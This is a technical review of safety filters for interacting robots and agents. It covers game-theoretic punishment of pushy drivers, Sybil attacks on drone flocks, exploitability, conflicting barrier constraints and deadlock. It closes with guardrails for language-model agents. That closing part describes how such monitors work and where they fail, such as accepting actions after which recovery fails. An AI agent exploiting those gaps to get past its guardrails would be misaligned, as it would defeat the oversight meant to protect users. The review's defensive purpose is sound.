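*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* accepts that a vehicle that can threaten pedestrians only with a collision would occasionally have to cause one. It calls this undesirable and unethical, and warns that a court might treat a death caused by such programming as premeditated. In the model, pedestrians also yield more often to heavier vehicles, which can do more harm, and this gives owners a reason to buy heavy vehicles.

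A worst-case filter prevents a car from credibly threatening to hit a pedestrian, but it can leave room for smaller penalties. The same review proposes making pedestrians uncomfortable by driving into their personal space, and also mentions horns and jets of water. A car could come uncomfortably close and still be able to stop, but it must make the pedestrian uncomfortable enough to yield without frightening them into stumbling into the road. The legal status of deliberately upsetting people is also unclear.

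A vehicle can also penalise pushy behaviour after the event. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, limit how much a driver can gain in the next encounter, and within that limit let the automated car do as well as it can. If $\pi_A$ is the car's policy, $M(\pi_A)$ the driver's best response, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ their expected payoffs, the punishment solves

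$$\max_{\pi_A}\ V_A\big(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_B\big(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)\big) \le \theta.$$

The cap $\theta$ sets the severity. Without a cap, the car does whatever is best for itself against a driver who responds as well as possible.

In an online game that tested this, a human driver and an automated car met at a one-lane bridge. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to cross. The car that started closer had the right of way, but the automated car backed off if the human drove onto the bridge anyway. If a participant did this, the automated car honked throughout the next round and drove slowly across the bridge first, which limited the participant's reward to 2 cents. If the participant then respected the right of way, the car went back to normal.

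In the simplified game used to compute the punishment, a driver earns about 12 cents by going first and 10 by waiting. Pushing in therefore gains 2 cents, but the punishment costs 8 to 10 cents in the next round. If the driver is equally likely to have the right of way or not in that round, pushing in is unprofitable when the chance of punishment exceeds about 22%.

About 15% of participants never pushed in. Among the rest, all 16 whose car didn't punish them pushed in again, and one described the car as "completely submissive". Of the 31 whose car did punish them, 14 stopped after the first time. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance ($p = 0.0016$). Participants also knew they were taking advantage of the car. Only 32% of the unpunished group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the punished group.

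The experiment can't separate the effect of the delay from that of the horn, though several participants said the delay had changed their minds. The experiment also guaranteed that everyone met the same car again in the next round. On a real road, a driver who pushes in may never see that car again, so the punishment would have to come from other cars in the fleet. Those cars would need to recognise the driver, and if they misidentified someone, they would delay a person who had done nothing wrong.

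Cooper and colleagues leave combining punishment with a car's safety systems to future work. Driving slowly is easy to reconcile with a filter in most places. But blocking a bridge is safe only if the other driver stops, so a worst-case filter might make the car back off again if that driver is prepared to hit it.

### Pushing a flock off course

A few attackers can also steer a whole team of robots that avoid each other. *Crowd Vetting* (Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil, 2020) studies a flock of drones following a moving target. Each drone adds up three velocities: one towards the target, one that matches its neighbours' speed, and one away from nearby robots, which grows as they come closer. If malicious robots crowd in from one side, the velocity away from them outweighs the velocity towards the target, and the flock drifts away without a collision.

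An attacker can also make honest robots give way to robots that don't exist. In this tactic, called a Sybil attack, the attacker sends messages under several false identities, and the honest robots avoid the positions reported in those messages.

Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues have honest robots vet their neighbours in two stages. Each robot first examines the radio signals that carried several rounds of messages, because messages from a single transmitter share physical features even when sent under different names. It then asks the neighbours it trusts for their opinions and takes a majority vote. In a simulated network with 1,000 honest robots, all in contact with each other, the vetting took 6 rounds of messages, compared with 43 when robots relied only on their own observations.

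The proof requires the signal test to be better than chance. It also requires that, among the neighbours any two robots share, the honest ones outnumber the malicious ones that use only their own identity. Those attackers' signals look genuine, so vetting doesn't expose them.

Vetting must also finish before the flock loses its target. If the robots can fly at $u_{\max}$, the target moves at $v$, and $k$ sets how strongly the target attracts the robots, the shortest time in which an attack could succeed is

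$$\Delta = \frac{u_{\max} - v}{k\,(u_{\max} + v)}.$$

In the simulation, these values were 4.5 metres per second, 2 metres per second and 3 per second, which gives 0.13 seconds. Three of the 13 robots turned malicious, and each invented one more robot. The honest robots identified them in time and kept following the target, but the attackers pushed slowly. If they had attacked at full speed, the honest robots would have had time to vet them only if all the rounds of messages fitted into 0.13 seconds.

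Once the robots had identified the attackers, they could ignore the invented ones and only had to fly around the three real ones, which were too few to block the way. Vetting therefore limits attackers to blocking the space that their own bodies can occupy. A robot that mistakenly trusts a false message swerves unnecessarily, and it may hit the sender if it dismisses a genuine one.

### Measuring exploitability

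Agents can learn to exploit their rivals without being taught to do so. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones rewarded only for winning races learned to block their opponents. In one race, a drone forced its rival so far outside that the rival hit the frame of a gate. A robot that competes with such agents needs a policy that performs well against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses.

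Wu and colleagues measure this with exploitability, which is how much a policy loses, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent best suited to beat it. For player 1 in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss,

$$\text{expl}(\pi^1) = V^* - \min_{\pi^2} J(\pi^1, \pi^2).$$

Here $J$ is player 1's expected payoff, and $V^*$ is the highest expected payoff player 1 can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors with one point for a win, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because the opponent can always play paper. Choosing each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

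In the main test, two four-legged robots play a game on a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide. Each tries to reach the line behind the other. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

A collision violates both robots' safety constraints, so Wu and colleagues blame only the robot that was approaching the other faster. Without such a rule, both could lose at once, the game would no longer be zero-sum, and their proof wouldn't apply. Most traffic accidents are not zero-sum, because both sides are worse off whoever is to blame.

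### The filtered game

In the method of Wu and colleagues, a robot first learns a worst-case filter by training against an adversary that tries to make it fail. It then learns to play with the filter already running. If $\phi^1$ and $\phi^2$ are the two robots' filters and $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, the robots train in a filtered game with

$$P_\phi(\cdot \mid s, a^1, a^2) = P\big(\cdot \mid s, \phi^1(s,a^1), \phi^2(s,a^2)\big).$$

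Each task policy proposes an action and observes the result of the action its filter lets through. It gets no separate penalty when the filter intervenes, but it learns that some proposals don't have their intended effect.

An equilibrium of this filtered game is a pair of policies where neither robot can gain by changing only its own policy. By the theorem, the filtered versions of these policies are also an equilibrium of the original game if both robots must use safe policies, meaning ones whose actions are safe whatever the other robot does.

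The proof is by contradiction. If a robot could gain by switching to another safe policy, it could make the same gain in the filtered game, because a perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged. But then the original pair wouldn't have been an equilibrium of the filtered game. Each policy therefore has zero exploitability against opponents who also play safely.

The filter must replace every unsafe action and never interfere with a safe one. An overcautious filter might block a safe quick turn, and the robot could then settle on a policy that an opponent can beat because the robot never turns quickly. In practice, robots also have to learn the equilibrium, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that they will.

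### Adding the filter after training

Wu and colleagues compared their method with four others that try to learn safety and the task together. They also gave each of those four policies the same filter after training, which made nine contestants in all. These are the average results of a tournament among them:

| How the policy learned safety | Win rate without filter | Safe rate without filter | Win rate with filter | Safe rate with filter |
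|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training round ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Violations reduce the reward | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| Fixed budget for violations | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Budget with an adjustable penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |
| Filter in place during training | – | – | 76.5% | 90.0% |

Adding the filter at deployment raised the safe rate, the share of games in which a robot committed no violation, by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. Policies trained without the filter kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct, and each correction interrupted their play. The policy trained with the filter learned to avoid most of these interruptions.

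In a second game, where one robot attacked a line and the other defended it, the filter hurt some policies badly. The policy whose training rounds had ended at each violation won 68.1% of games without the filter and 46.0% with it, while its safe rate stayed at about 69%. The policy trained with the filter won 77.5% of these games. Adding a filter to a finished policy may therefore make the policy easier to beat without making it safer.

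Wu and colleagues estimated exploitability in the first game by looking for the strongest opponent among the nine contestants. Against the policy trained with the filter, the best opponent's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 0.11. Against the other methods, this margin was between 0.54 and 0.75. These estimates are lower bounds, because true exploitability depends on the best possible opponent and none of the contestants had trained specifically to beat the finished policy.

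The hardware tests used a human opponent, with ten trials in each role. As an attacker, the robot trained with its filter reached the line in seven trials and avoided violations in eight. As a defender, it stopped the human in seven and avoided violations in nine. The next best method succeeded in five and six trials, only one or two fewer. The human moved fastest against the robot trained with its filter, which suggests that this robot was harder to beat than its success counts indicate.

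### Opponents who accept unsafe actions

The theorem covers only opponents who restrict themselves to safe actions. An action that is unsafe in the worst-case sense may still avoid a crash if the other player gets out of the way, and a player whose opponent has a safety filter can rely on the opponent to do so.

Suppose two robots are equally far from a gap that fits only one at a time, and the first one through scores a point. Advancing is unsafe because the other robot might advance too. If both robots use safety filters, they both wait and the game is a draw. Neither can do better with another safe action, so their exploitability is zero when only safe policies are considered.

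If a robot that has no filter and always advances replaces one of them, the remaining filtered robot waits and its opponent scores every time. If the filtered robot could also advance, they would collide, and whichever was moving slightly faster would be at fault. With evenly matched robots and a collision worth one point to the robot not at fault, each would win half of the collisions and average zero points. The value of the full game is therefore zero, but the filtered robot loses a point per round. Its exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game.

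A perfect worst-case filter still keeps the robot from causing a safety violation, so an opponent can only stop it from completing its task. The rule for assigning fault doesn't deter the opponent, because it applies only after a collision, which the filter prevents.

Four of the nine contestants that Wu and colleagues tested had no filter, and none of them beat the filtered policy by a wide margin. But those four had learned to beat copies of themselves, which didn't reliably give way. A harder test would keep the filtered policy fixed and train a new, unfiltered opponent against it. That opponent could learn which of its own moves trigger the filter, and use them whenever it needs room.

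The robot could train against such opponents too, and learn to avoid gaps where it would have to back down. But in the example, it starts in front of the gap and has no better choice. There it would need a rule that penalises pushing in even when nobody crashes, such as the fine for cyclists or the slow crossing at the bridge.

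## What happens when safety constraints conflict?

Safety constraints are infeasible when no action satisfies all of them, which may happen when neighbours close in on a robot from both sides. A robot that only gives up a gap to another robot still has a safe action, because it can wait. In a deadlock, the robots satisfy every constraint by standing still, but none of them reaches its goal. Fixing one of these failures can cause the other, since robots that keep further apart get stuck more easily, and a push that frees a stuck robot may move it too close to a neighbour.

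### One robot between two neighbours

Put robot M on a line between two others, L on its left and R on its right. Both drive towards M at 1 metre per second, and each gap exceeds the required separation by $h = 0.5$ metres. With $\alpha = 1$, M's velocity $v$ (positive to the right) must satisfy

$$v - 1 \ge -0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -1 - v \ge -0.5.$$

The constraint for L requires $v \ge 0.5$, and the constraint for R requires $v \le -0.5$. M can satisfy either constraint, but not both.

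M's motion can only shift margin from one side to the other. The two margins total 1 metre and together shrink by 2 metres per second, however M moves. If L and R keep driving, at least one margin will run out within half a second.

Infeasibility doesn't make a collision certain, because L and R may still brake. If they had kept to their half-shares, each would be approaching at no more than 0.25 metres per second, and M could have stood still. On an open floor M might also escape sideways, but sideways motion doesn't immediately change the distance to either neighbour, so it doesn't help satisfy M's constraints. Loosening the constraints to $\alpha = 2$ doesn't help either. Standing still then satisfies both at $h = 0.5$, but only for an instant, and the margins run out at the same moment as before.

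### Three robots that all cooperate

L and R caused the problem by ignoring their shares. But when robots control acceleration and need time to stop, a group may have no way to stay safe even if every member does its best. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, prove this for barriers based on stopping distance.

Their construction works with three robots, L, M and R, that can each accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared along either axis of the floor and must stay at least 1 metre apart. M is at rest, and L and R are each 1.08 metres from it and approaching it at 0.5 metres per second.

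Each pair is safe on its own. If L brakes while M backs away from it, the gap between them shrinks by 6.25 centimetres, and it can shrink by 8 before they reach the 1 metre limit. But M can't back away from both L and R. Without M's help, L and R each need 12.5 centimetres to stop. Half a second later, some pair has come within 1 metre, even if the robots also swerve as hard as they can.

All three pairwise barriers were positive at the start. Each is calculated as if M will use its full braking power on that pair, so M's braking counts twice. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) uses the established name "leaky corners" for such states, which lie inside every pairwise safe set but outside the safe set of the whole group. Finding them exactly requires analysing all the robots together, which becomes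 impractical as the number of robots grows.

Designing the barriers as if the robots brake more weakly than they do leaves extra room, but doesn't remove the problem in large teams. If the barriers assume a fraction $\theta$ of the real braking power, a line of $m$ robots can still reach a doomed state whenever $\theta(m-1) > 1$. At a quarter of the real power, this can happen with as few as six robots.

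### Loss of safety begins with a conflict

Wu and colleagues call it a conflict when a robot can satisfy each of its constraints alone but not all of them together. They distinguish this from a single constraint that the robot can't satisfy at all, for instance because the filter overestimates its brakes. Under their assumptions, the second kind of failure never comes first, so any loss of safety must begin with a conflict. The proof has three steps:

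1. While a barrier is nonnegative, it never demands more acceleration than the robots' assumed braking power. Each robot can therefore satisfy each constraint on its own.
2. If the robots involved in a constraint always had an acceptable action and took it, the barrier would stay positive.
3. So if a barrier does reach zero, one of those robots must have lacked an acceptable action earlier. By step 1, its constraints must have excluded each other.

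The theorem covers robots that control their acceleration on a plane, in continuous time. It assumes that the filter never overestimates how hard a robot can brake, that people's acceleration stays within a known limit, and that every constraint has some margin when it first applies. Every robot must also apply its filter's action whenever there is one. A task policy that learns behind such a filter can violate safety only after producing a conflict, but it can learn routes that produce conflicts more often.

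The researchers' filter, OntoCBF, works out which constraints apply from a formal description of the robots and their loads. They tested it in a simulated warehouse where people ignored the robots. In all 466 cases where a distance fell below its limit, a robot involved had faced conflicting constraints within the previous second. Only 1.9% to 3.3% of all robot steps came that soon after a conflict, so chance can't explain the match.

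These failures were common. With eight robots and four people, 22% of 40-second runs contained a violation. With 32 robots, 70% did, compared with 100% when the filter was off. The violations were usually shallow, and the median one intruded at its deepest by 10% to 17% of the required distance. In more than half of them, the robot wasn't moving towards the person or robot that came too close.

### Slack, priorities and dropped constraints

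A filter has to output something when its constraints conflict. One option is to let the robot violate each constraint by some amount, called slack, and to penalise the slack heavily. For M, this gives

$$\min_{v,\,\delta_L,\,\delta_R} (v - v^{\text{task}})^2 + \mu(\delta_L^2 + \delta_R^2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \ge 0.5 - \delta_L, \quad -v \ge 0.5 - \delta_R.$$

With a large penalty $\mu$, M almost stands still and violates both constraints equally. OntoCBF does this with $\mu = 1000$ whenever it finds no exact solution. Designers can also rank the constraints, so that M satisfies the one for L and then does what it can about R, or drop the constraint for R altogether. Suppose M's task policy requests 1 metre per second to the right, and L and R drive on:

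| Treatment | M's first velocity | Margin to L | Margin to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slack | 0 m/s | Lasts 0.5 s | Lasts 0.5 s |
| Priority for L | 0.5 m/s | Never runs out | Lasts 0.32 s |
| R's constraint dropped | 1 m/s | Stays at 0.5 m | Lasts 0.25 s |

Equal slack keeps the violation of each constraint small but guarantees safety for neither neighbour. Giving L priority keeps the guarantee for L but makes M hit R sooner, which may be the right choice if L is a person and R is a padded cart. Dropping the constraint for R also protects L, but it lets M drive at R as fast as its task policy commands.

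Slack is compatible with a guarantee if designers know its maximum. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, show how. If the slack never exceeds $\delta_m$, then

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h - \delta_m,$$

and $h$ can't fall below $-\delta_m/\gamma$ if it starts above that value. With $\gamma = 1$ and a maximum slack of 0.5, a barrier that measures the gap in metres could be wrong by up to half a metre, so the designers require an extra half metre from the start. Raising the penalty can't shrink this allowance to nothing, because part of the slack comes from the limit on braking.

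The proof relies on a central controller that commands every robot. No allowance would be large enough for M, because L and R keep approaching and the slack M needs keeps growing.

### Avoiding crowded encounters

It is better not to get caught in the middle. Choi and colleagues divide the work among three layers:

1. A task policy, trained by reinforcement learning, learns to avoid having several other agents close by at once.
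2. If others do come close, a ranking step picks the neighbour with the lowest barrier value, which is the one that needs the most urgent response.
3. A safety filter corrects the action for that pair.

Two agents are "close" when they are within a computed conflict range of each other. Beyond that range, an agent can avoid another whatever the other does, but within it the two may need to cooperate. If an agent has only one neighbour within range, it can concentrate on that neighbour while the other agents can still keep clear of them both. In tests with small drones, the required separation was 0.5 metres and the conflict range was 1 metre.

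Training penalizes the policy only when at least two other agents are inside the range, and only for those that are moving closer. It doesn't penalize ordinary encounters between two agents, which the filter can handle. The filter is off for the first half of training, and then the required separation grows from zero to its final value, so that the policy can learn the task before the safety constraints restrict it.

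The guarantee covers only pairs of agents. The filter ignores every neighbour except the most urgent one, and two neighbours avoiding the same agent can collide. The tested version is also cooperative, meaning that both agents solve the same small program and each carries out its own part.

In a simulation with eight drones, twice as many as in training, near-collisions took up none of the recorded time, compared with 9.1% for a method that learned its barriers from experience and 8.8% for a standard hand-designed barrier. Three real drones that had to pass through two shared waypoints finished in 12.95 seconds. With a policy trained without the filter but flown with it, they took 25.29 seconds, because the filter pushed one drone away from a waypoint and it had to come round again.

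The researchers also simulated air taxis, which can't stop in mid-air. Eight routes merged into one in the first test, and two streams with 16 vehicles in total crossed in the second. The percentages are shares of the recorded time, averaged over 25 runs:

| Test | Training | Mean travel time | Near-collisions | Several others in conflict range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | No filter | 676 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
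| Merging | Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging | Filter and crowding penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing | No filter | 987 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing | Filter only | 781 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing | Filter and crowding penalty | 661 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method was much faster in both tests but clearly safer only in the merging test. Even there, it spent a larger share of the time in crowded encounters than the policy trained without a filter, partly because its flights were shorter. Multiplied by the travel times, the shares come to about 14 and 16 seconds. Training with the filter but without the crowding penalty more than doubled near-collisions at the crossing, so a policy doesn't learn to avoid conflicts just because a filter is running.

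OntoCBF gives similar evidence that a policy can learn to avoid conflicts between constraints. Penalising the policy whenever its filter had no solution reduced these cases by 18% to 41%. The share of runs with a violation fell from 22% to 12% in the eight-robot warehouse, but only from 70% to 65% with 32 robots.

### Measuring how much choice is left

An ordinary filter gives no warning before its last acceptable action disappears. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, measure how close a robot is to that point. If its constraints are $c_\ell \cdot u \ge \beta_\ell$ and its possible actions form the set $\mathcal{U}$, the joint-feasibility margin is

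$$\gamma^\star = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \ \min_\ell \ (c_\ell \cdot u - \beta_\ell).$$

The margin is the amount by which the best available action satisfies the constraint it satisfies least. If the margin is negative, no action satisfies all the constraints. For M, the best action is to stand still, which misses both constraints by 0.5, so the margin is $-0.5$. When M's neighbours were a metre further away on each side, the margin was $+0.5$.

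The calculation also shows which constraints cause the conflict. Adding half of $v \ge 0.5$ to half of $-v \ge 0.5$ gives $0 \ge 0.5$, which is impossible. Both weights are one half, so L and R contribute equally to the conflict.

At each step, the controller compares nine actions. One is the ordinary filter's choice, one gives the largest margin now, and seven are blends of the two. For each action, the controller predicts the state one step later and computes the margin there. If any of the predicted margins exceed a threshold, it selects, from those actions, the one closest to the ordinary filter's choice. Otherwise, it selects the action with the largest predicted margin.

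One test shows why looking ahead is necessary. A drone that had to stay within radio range of two fixed stations was flying away from both. Its margin was 12.0 metres per second squared, but the ordinary filter's next action would have reduced it to $-0.19$ half a second later, when the drone could have satisfied either constraint alone but not both. Shifting that action three eighths of the way towards the largest-margin action left a margin of 1.46.

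Yang and He then simulated four drones that had to reach a ship without breaking a chain of radio links. In an easy version, the new controller never changed a command. In a harder version, it completed all 20 runs, while the ordinary filter ran out of acceptable actions about 32 seconds into every run. The new controller first changed a command a second or two before that point. The 20 starting positions differed by at most 2 metres along each axis, so the runs are small variations on one scenario.

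The prediction assumes that the other drones will carry out the commands their own filters would normally choose. If a neighbour accelerates towards the drone by 1 metre per second squared more than predicted, the margin can shrink by that much at once, before the neighbour's new position and speed make any difference. A higher threshold can compensate for such errors for one step. But the method predicts only one step ahead, and it doesn't guarantee that a good action will exist at the step after.

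### Deadlock as a balance of forces

Now let two robots meet head-on, each with its goal behind the other. As the spare distance between them runs out, both filters reduce the forward speed to zero. Standing still satisfies every constraint, so no filter detects a problem. (Guardrails on language-model agents can also block each other.)

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, explain the standstill as a balance of forces. When a quadratic program filters robot $i$'s velocity, its solution always has the form

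$$u_i = u_i^{\text{task}} + \frac12 \sum_j \mu_{ij}\,(p_i - p_j).$$

The task policy pulls the robot towards its goal, and each neighbour $j$ pushes it directly away. The number $\mu_{ij}$ acts like the stiffness of a spring and is zero unless the constraint for that neighbour is holding the robot back. In deadlock $u_i = 0$, so the pushes exactly cancel the pull. Only neighbours at exactly the required separation can push a stationary robot, so deadlocks lie on the edge of the safe set.

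Requesting a higher speed doesn't free a robot from deadlock. If one robot's task policy requests 3 metres per second and the other's requests 1, the filters cancel both requests in full. Grover and colleagues prove that two robots always end up in deadlock if they and their goals lie on one line with each goal beyond the other robot, however strongly the task policies drive them towards their goals. Three identical robots at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each with a goal on the far side, also deadlock.

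Two robots rarely line up this exactly. In tests with real robots, sensor noise made the alignment so hard to achieve that the researchers had to start the pair in a simulated deadlock. Three real robots did deadlock on their own. The number of possible contact patterns in a deadlock grows from 1 with two robots to 4 with three and 18 with four, so a complete analysis soon becomes impractical.

*Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, finds the same balance in robots that control acceleration. Limits on acceleration don't affect this balance, because a robot in deadlock commands zero acceleration.

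### Rotation, changed speeds and unequal yielding

A random nudge frees the robots only briefly, because the controller that got them stuck then takes over again. Grover and colleagues propose that when the robots have almost stopped but are still far from their goals, they circle their common centre at exactly the required separation until they have swapped places. They then drive on, and the distance between them never shrinks again.

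The proof covers two robots, and three robots when each is at the safety distance from the other two. The robots need room to turn, and all of them must recognise the deadlock and turn the same way.

A doorway has no room for circling. Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023), in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, keep the robots on their paths and change only their speeds, before they get stuck. Suppose two robots of length $l$ approach a doorway at the same speed from the same distance $d$. If one speeds up by a factor $\zeta$, it must clear the doorway before the other arrives:

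$$\frac{d+l}{\zeta v} \le \frac{d}{v}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \zeta \ge 1 + \frac{l}{d}.$$

At a distance of one robot length, the factor is 2, which is the main result. At four lengths it is only 1.25, so the penalty for an early change is much smaller. The method needs a nearly symmetrical meeting, and the robots must notice the symmetry in time. It also needs a small difference in speed to settle which robot goes first. If the speeds are exactly equal, a central auction decides.

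In *LIVEPOINT*, Chen and Chandra (2025) use a similar change of speed, but compute the safety constraint directly from a cloud of points measured by the robot's sensors. A small angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity triggers the change of speed. They report no collisions or deadlocks in simulated doorways and intersections.

Unequal yielding makes the robots differ from the outset. Rostomyan and colleagues add a cost to the central controller's program that depends on a yielding matrix. Its entry $q_{ij}$ expresses how strongly robot $i$ takes precedence over robot $j$. For two robots, the part that breaks the tie is

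$$u_m\,(q_{12} - q_{21})(u_1 - u_2),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are accelerations and $u_m$ is the strongest braking, a negative number. If $q_{12}$ is larger than $q_{21}$, the cost is lowest when robot 1 accelerates more, so robot 2 yields.

The controller can't settle into a deadlock if every stationary robot's own task controller requests forward acceleration and one robot takes precedence over all the others. The safety constraint in this method depends on stopping distance, which a small acceleration doesn't immediately change at zero speed. The cost alone then determines what the robots do, and it always makes at least one of them move. This rules out a permanent standstill, but doesn't prove that every robot gets through in a reasonable time.

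The matrix sets preferences instead of a fixed order, so the order can change. In a simulation with two robots, the one with precedence broke down 10 metres before the crossing, and the other went first.

| Method | Who must take part | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Every robot in the deadlock | Room to turn, and a two- or three-robot deadlock of the right shape |
| Changed speeds | Both robots in the meeting | Early detection, and a speed difference or an auction |
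| Unequal yielding | Every robot, through a central controller | One robot ranked above all others |

### Could learners settle into fixed habits of yielding?

Rostomyan and colleagues set the yielding preferences by hand. We can only infer what would happen if each robot learned its own preferences, but a small game gives some idea.

Two filtered robots meet at a doorway, and each either yields or pushes ahead. If one yields and the other pushes, the one that yields loses 1 second and the other loses none. If both yield or both push, they stand still and lose 5 seconds each. Against a robot that pushes with probability $p$, a robot loses an average of $p + 5(1-p)$ seconds by yielding and $5p$ seconds by pushing. Yielding is better when $p$ is above $5/9$, or about 56%.

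Suppose the same two robots meet every day, and at first A pushes 60% of the time and B 50%. At those rates, B does better by yielding and A by pushing. As each learns, the other's better choice becomes clearer, until A never yields and B always does. This is efficient for the pair, since they lose only 1 second per meeting, but the whole delay falls on B. The habits also fail with new partners, since two robots like A stand face to face and two like B wait for each other.

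In a large fleet whose robots don't recognise each other, the robots can't settle into such roles. Pushing works better than yielding when fewer than 56% of the robots push, and worse when more do. As the robots adapt, the share that pushes therefore stays around 56%, and about half of all meetings end in a standstill.

A rule based on a visible cue, such as giving way to the robot on the right, solves both problems because one policy can then contain both roles. Robots in the game wouldn't learn to break this rule as long as the robot with the right of way stands its ground, because pushing in out of turn would lose them 5 seconds instead of 1. If that robot backs down after half a second, pushing in loses less time than waiting, and others can learn to do it, as pedestrians learn to step in front of a car that always stops.

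## Which guarantees carry over to a language-model agent?

Some guarantees carry over to language-model agents, which act by calling tools that send email, move money or edit files. For example, a guardrail can enforce a spending cap however the agent and everyone around it behave. But many of the harms these agents could do can't be measured the way a robot's filter can usually measure the distance to the next robot. A ban on leaking personal information can't be enforced with the same certainty as a spending cap, because something has to judge which messages contain personal information.

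### The parts of a filter, translated

Pandya and colleagues design their guardrail by translating a robot's filter part by part. For an agent that shops online, the translation looks like this:

| Part | Robot near a person | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds | The cart, the user's bank balance, what the user wants |
| Observation | Sensor readings | The text of the web page and the history so far |
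| Action | A change of speed or direction | A piece of text, such as a click or a tool call |
| Dynamics | Physics, and how the person moves | The shop's software, and how other people respond |
| Failure set | Too small a distance | An order above the budget |
| Fallback | Braking | Refusing, or removing items from the cart |

They define failure by outcomes. For a shopping agent, the failure margin is the budget minus the cart total, however the agent describes its purchases.

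In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) similarly adapt the safe set to conversations. They apply it to the whole conversation because a mental-health chatbot can drift into giving bad advice through replies that each look acceptable. One model proposes a reply, and a second model approves it, requests another or redirects the conversation. They have used this framework for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They don't claim an absolute guarantee, because the system can't determine the state of a conversation with certainty and social norms are hard to turn into tests.

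The same difficulty affects any rule about meaning. *BarrierSteer* (2026) steers a language model with barrier functions learned from the model's internal state. The paper rules out a worst-case guarantee, because that would require a classifier that is correct on every possible prompt and response. Training data cover only a tiny part of that space, and an internal state that looks safe can still lead to unsafe text.

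Irreversible actions cause a different problem. A barrier function lets a robot approach danger gradually and correct its course at every step. A language-model agent can approach a budget limit gradually too, but sending a confidential email is a single step that can't be undone, so the guardrail has to make the right decision before the email is sent.

Refusing is a good fallback only when the situation won't get worse while the agent does nothing. Nothing changes if the agent refuses to send an email, but if it refuses to cancel a subscription that renews at midnight, the user pays for another year.

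### A safety value computed from text

Pandya and colleagues compute how close the agent will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

Here $z$ is the recent history of text observations and actions, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $\ell(s_t)$ is the failure margin at step $t$. If $V(z)$ is negative, failure is unavoidable.

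Suppose a cart contains items costing \$40, \$35, \$20 and \$15, the budget is \$50, and the agent can remove two items before checkout. Only the total at checkout counts. Removing the two most expensive items leaves \$35, which is \$15 under budget, so the value is \$15. If the agent removes the \$15 item first, the total falls from \$110 to \$95, but the lowest total it can then reach is \$55, so the value drops to $-\$5$. A guardrail that checks only the next step would miss this mistake because the lower total looks like progress.

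The researchers approximate the value with reinforcement learning. They train a network to satisfy

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ are the state and history after action $a$. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, whereas the minimum here keeps track of the worst moment. The discount factor $\gamma$, set to 0.99, makes the repeated updates converge.

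The network is a small language model with one billion parameters, and its scores for possible next words serve as the values $Q$. The guardrail uses these values in both its monitor, which rejects any proposed action with a negative $Q$, and its recovery policy, which picks the action with the highest $Q$. The same guardrail can supervise different agents without access to their internals. Training took 66 to 150 hours on a single graphics card and requires a simulator that reports the true failure margin.

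A robot's worst-case filter takes the minimum value over everything other agents might do next, but Pandya and colleagues define their value with an average over possible next states. If an action has a 90% chance of leading to a future value of 3 and a 10% chance of leading to $-1$, the average is 2.6, so the monitor can accept an action that fails one time in ten. Even a perfectly trained version would therefore not give a worst-case guarantee when outcomes are uncertain. The researchers also claim no formal guarantee for the trained version.

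### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, a simulated car that can't stop has to pass two obstacles at a constant speed. A language model reads a description of the scene and chooses left, right or straight ahead. These results are for each controller driving the whole way:

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter given the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
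| Guardrail trained on outcomes | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Newer models may steer much better without special training. The comparison between the two trained models is more informative because it suggests that learning from real outcomes works better than learning from a model's assessment of what is safe.

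The monitor still rejected only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy failed to keep the car safe, though it correctly accepted 99% of the actions from which the policy could. Accepting an action from which recovery fails is the error that matters most in a safety filter, and the induction that proves a robot's filter safe requires that the filter never make it.

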